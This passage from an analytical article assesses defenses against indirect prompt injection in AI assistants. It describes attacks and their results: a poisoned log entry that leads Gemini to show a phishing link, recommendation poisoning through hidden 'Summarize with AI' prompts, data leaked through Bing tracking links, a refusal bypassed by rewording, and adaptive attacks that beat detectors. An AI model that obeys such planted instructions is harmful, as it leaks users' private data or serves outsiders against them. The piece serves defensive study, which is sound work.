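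The security company Forcepoint also looked for such pages. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

Google's scan could not have detected most of the attacks that Matan and Tenable describe. It covered public web pages and left social media for a separate study. Text planted in a company's logs, a person's search history or a private email would not appear in a web archive. The scan also looked for known patterns, so it would tend to miss a careful attacker who had invented a new one. It measures how many people are trying the simplest version of the attack in public, not how many assistants followed the planted instructions.

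The clearest case of outsiders using the technique for gain involves ordinary businesses. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant saves that in its memory, it may favor the company in later, unrelated conversations.

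In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already predicted both undisclosed advertising through planted prompts and instructions that persist in memory. The companies gain influence over the assistant's advice, though Microsoft doesn't describe them stealing anything. The assistant still serves an outsider's interests at its user's expense, and the user sees only a button that offers a summary.

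## Would the recommended defenses work?

Most of Tenable's recommendations would help a company notice an attack like the ones on Gemini, but few would stop it. Filters and specially trained models block many planted instructions, yet researchers who adapt their attacks to a defense usually get through. The most promising approach, which Tenable hardly mentioned in September 2025, is to restrict what an assistant can do once it has read text written by a stranger.

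### Tenable's advice

In its blog post, Tenable told companies to find out where they have AI tools and to enforce strict policies on them. The press release, which CXO Insight Middle East also carried, added four recommendations for security teams. SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine reported a few more. Without the duplicates, the list is as follows:

| Advice | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|
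| Know where AI tools are in use and enforce policies on them | Customer |
| Treat AI features as active attack surfaces | Both |
| Assume that hostile text will reach them | Both |
| Sanitize input and validate its context | Mostly the assistant's maker |
| Audit logs, search histories and integrations | Customer |
| Monitor tool calls and outbound requests | Maker, and customers whose product gives them the records |
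| Test regularly for prompt injection | Both, but only the maker can fix what the tests find |

Sanitizing input means removing or neutralizing dangerous text before a program processes it. Neither press account explains "context validation", which presumably means checking that a piece of text belongs where it appears. A company that buys Gemini can do little about either, because Google decides how to assemble the prompt. A company that builds its own assistant on someone else's model counts as the maker, so all of the advice applies to it.

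### One poisoned log entry

Suppose a company uses Gemini Cloud Assist as it was before Google's fix. A stranger sends a web request with instructions in the User-Agent field, the server logs it, and an administrator asks Gemini to explain the entry.

An inventory of AI tools would show the company that it has Cloud Assist. A policy of switching the feature off would stop the attack, but the company would lose the feature. If the policy allows Cloud Assist, the attacker's log entry still reaches it. Treating the feature as an attack surface and assuming that hostile text will reach it don't block anything by themselves. But they might make the administrator suspicious of a link in a log summary, and Tenable's attack needed the administrator to follow that link and enter a password.

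Sanitizing the input is more likely to work. Google could have made the attacker's punctuation harmless, so that Gemini would still read the planted text as part of the User-Agent field. That might have stopped the attack with Tenable's exact text, but it wouldn't have removed the instructions. When Pandey and Bhujang attacked a different model, a false claim to be the security administrator corrupted about half of the summaries without any forged ending.

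Context validation might also catch the entry, since a User-Agent field normally holds a short browser description, not sentences addressed to Gemini. An attacker could respond by writing something shorter or by using a log field where ordinary sentences are common, such as an error message.

An audit could find the instructions, which are readable in the log, but it would have to happen before an administrator asked Gemini about that entry. If the auditor used Gemini to go through the logs, the audit would trigger the attack.

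Monitoring Gemini's tool calls would probably miss the attack that Tenable demonstrated, because Gemini only wrote a summary and the administrator's browser sent the request to the phishing site. Monitoring would be more useful against the version that Tenable projected but did not test, in which Gemini searches the customer's cloud assets. Listing assets is an odd response to a request to explain a log entry, and software can look for it.

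Regular testing could have revealed the flaw if the testers had thought to plant text in a log, which is how Tenable found it. A customer who found it could only have told Google and stopped using the feature until Google fixed it.

Of the defenses Tenable recommends, only switching Cloud Assist off would certainly have stopped the entry. Google's remedy, making links in log summaries unclickable, is not on Tenable's list.

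### Google already had layers

Matan called for "layered defenses that prevent small cracks from becoming systemic exposures". Layers help most when they cover different routes and fail for different reasons. According to Tenable, Gemini already had several when its researchers tested it. Gemini redirected links through a Google address, cut off suspicious output, and sometimes refused to answer when it detected a prompt injection. These defenses made the researchers work harder, but the link and output filters protected only Gemini's visible reply, and the browsing tool sent data out by another route. The researchers got past the refusal by rewording their request.

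Shi and colleagues measured how much adding layers of defense can help. They gave Gemini made-up conversations that each contained a secret, such as a passport number, and then had the user ask for a summary of an email or calendar invitation. Text planted in the email or invitation had to make Gemini leak the secret and work across many different conversations.

The researchers used automated attacks that generate a text, measure how close it comes to working, and revise it. The strongest of these succeeded almost every time in nearly all settings against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

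They then tried eight defenses. Four changed the prompt, for example by marking the untrusted text or having another model paraphrase it. The other four tried to detect an attack. One flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability. The researchers set it to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because an attacker can write normal sentences. The researchers also adapted the attacks to each defense. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, the adapted attack did at least as well as one developed against the undefended model.

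The most effective defense was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told Gemini not to reveal private information. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The results for the strongest attack, when it tried to steal a passport number through a calendar event, were:

| Model | Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | None | 100% |
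| Gemini 2.0 | Warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Training against attacks | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Training and warning | 6.2% |

Combining the warning with training worked best, which supports Matan's call for layered defenses, although the warning accounted for most of the improvement. Training helped more with email than with the calendar, cutting the same attack's success rate on email from 99.8% to 53.6%. Google had included the email tool in the training data but not the calendar tool.

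The warning would be hard to use in a real product because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as giving a travel agent their passport number. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning might work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call. They tested the model by itself, though, and the public version of Gemini has further protections.

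### Attackers who adapt

A company that follows Tenable's advice to test regularly could easily and wrongly conclude that it is safe if it uses a fixed list of known attacks. In the Gemini study, researchers reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 then produced the much higher figures above.

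In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same problem across the field. They attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defenses.

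Four of the defenses were detectors, separate models that inspect text and block what looks like an attack. They are the closest match to the input checks Tenable recommends. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector could catch them only by also blocking a lot of harmless text. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

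These tests were demanding because the attacking program received the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not have, and the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. But more than 500 people also tried to break the defenses in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario. Automated tests can miss attacks that people find. In the subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the two approaches, the automated search succeeded in only 69%.

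Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and most of the planted instructions Google found on public web pages were crude. Willison (2025) argues that a defense that works 99% of the time isn't good enough. He points out that the standard fix for SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, works every time if programmers apply it correctly, and that no database would be safe if it worked only 99% of the time. A filter reduces the number of successful attacks while most attackers are careless, but it's a poor reason to give an assistant access to something valuable, because a careful attacker can keep trying until something works.

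### Have newer models solved the problem?

Developers now publish results on prompt injection in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The results have improved, but they depend heavily on what the assistant is doing.

In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would succeed within 20 tries (1 − 0.822²⁰). The actual rate was well below that even after 200, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Still, an attacker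 who can send many emails has a much better chance of success than one who can send only one.

In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by an outside company, Gray Swan. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticized the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking such attacks. Both could be true, because the system card covers several tests, and Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on coding and computer use.

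TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. These results are especially relevant to Matan's argument because attacks through outside content can turn an assistant against its user.

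According to a review of Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, resistance to indirect prompt injection had improved again. Developers use different tests and allow different numbers of attempts, so their figures do not form a single trend. The improvement is real, but none of these results guarantees protection.

### Planning for a model that can be fooled

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Databases already separate commands from data, but training and detectors can only try to add that separation to language models afterwards.

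This argument explains why better scores do not create a security boundary, but it doesn't prove that models will always be easy to fool. Shi and colleagues, who have every reason to want a complete fix, also report an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve the problem.

David C therefore recommends limiting the harm a fooled model can do. Ordinary software, whose rules do not change with the wording of a prompt, should restrict the system's actions. He endorses a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Gemini could still explain a stranger's log entry after reading it, but could not search the company's cloud assets. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C says, it may be a bad use for a language model.

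He also supports Tenable's advice on monitoring. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal them. But a customer will not see those failures if the attacker practices on their own account. Google is in a much better position to notice them.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts this approach into practice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a set of rules before every tool call.

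Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The first model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarize them, and emails the result. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add another email, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. If the program contains a choice between two actions, untrusted text may affect which one it takes but cannot add a third.

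Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. Despite the low average, using CaMeL this way left a serious weakness. They built a system with one agent to read a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate them, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator never obeyed the instruction, but it copied the resulting text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Tenable's *HackedGPT* attack crossed from one model to another in much the same way.

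The researchers sent trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. The separation also made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly describes the original CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in a standard test while performing comparably on the tasks.

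Other evidence is less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a paper that introduces another prompt-injection test, tried a simplified control based on CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Progent, another system that restricts agents' privileges, did no better and cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defense that clearly helped was a model trained to resist injections, although Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack had succeeded against that kind of model 96% of the time in a different test. *INFUSE* did not test the full CaMeL system, and it limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. Even so, the result suggests that a company can't expect a partial copy of CaMeL to protect it as well as the full system would.

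CaMeL would not have solved all of Gemini's problems either. It could have stopped a poisoned log entry from making Gemini search for cloud assets, and its rules could have stopped the browsing tool from putting saved information in a web address. But the second model has to read a log to summarize it, and planted text can still affect what that model writes. A phishing link could appear in the summary unless a separate rule removed it. CaMeL also would not ensure that the summary was true, so Neaves's attack, which hid an intruder's network address, might still work.

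### "Resilient by design"

In the Trifecta press release, Matan called for AI environments that are "resilient by design, not by reaction". In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT*, which he co-wrote, concluded that prompt injection "will probably not be fixed systematically in the near future". These statements are compatible if resilience means that a system does little harm when an attacker fools its model, but not if it means that attackers cannot fool the model.

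*HackedGPT* points toward the second meaning when it advises AI companies to make sure their safety mechanisms work properly, to limit the damage from prompt injection. Its own example shows how difficult that is. OpenAI checked whether links were safe before ChatGPT displayed them, but the check always trusted addresses belonging to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's search results use tracking links that redirect to other websites. Tenable's researchers created a page for each letter of the alphabet, got Bing to list the pages, and used their tracking links to leak private information one letter at a time.

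Ordinary software can contain mistakes too, but its makers can correct one like this, as OpenAI could by no longer trusting those links. Nobody can list every sentence that might fool a model, so limiting damage is a more realistic goal than perfect resistance. It is also the best reading of Matan's phrase. However, an assistant that loses privileges whenever it reads a stranger's email is less useful for answering email.

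### Tenable's commercial interest

Tenable sells products for securing AI and cloud systems, and its post on the Trifecta ends by directing readers to Tenable Cloud Security. The advice to find every AI tool in use and enforce policies on it matches what Tenable sells most closely, but it has the least bearing on the three attacks. Even if a company had a complete inventory of its AI tools, including Cloud Assist, the poisoned log entry would still have reached Gemini.

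People with no Tenable products to sell support the rest of the advice. David C also tells organizations to monitor tool calls, and Shi and colleagues argue for several layers of defense and continual testing. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, a claim Tenable doesn't make in its recommendations.

Tenable's own AI agent, Hexa AI, follows stricter principles than the company recommended to its readers in 2025. *The agentic harness for Tenable Hexa AI* (Agrawal, 2026) says that Tenable limits what the agent can see and do, has people approve changes, and records every action. This account is also marketing, since Tenable offers Hexa AI to paying customers of its main platform. But limits on access and human approval would do more to contain an assistant that has been manipulated than most of the advice that came with the Trifecta.
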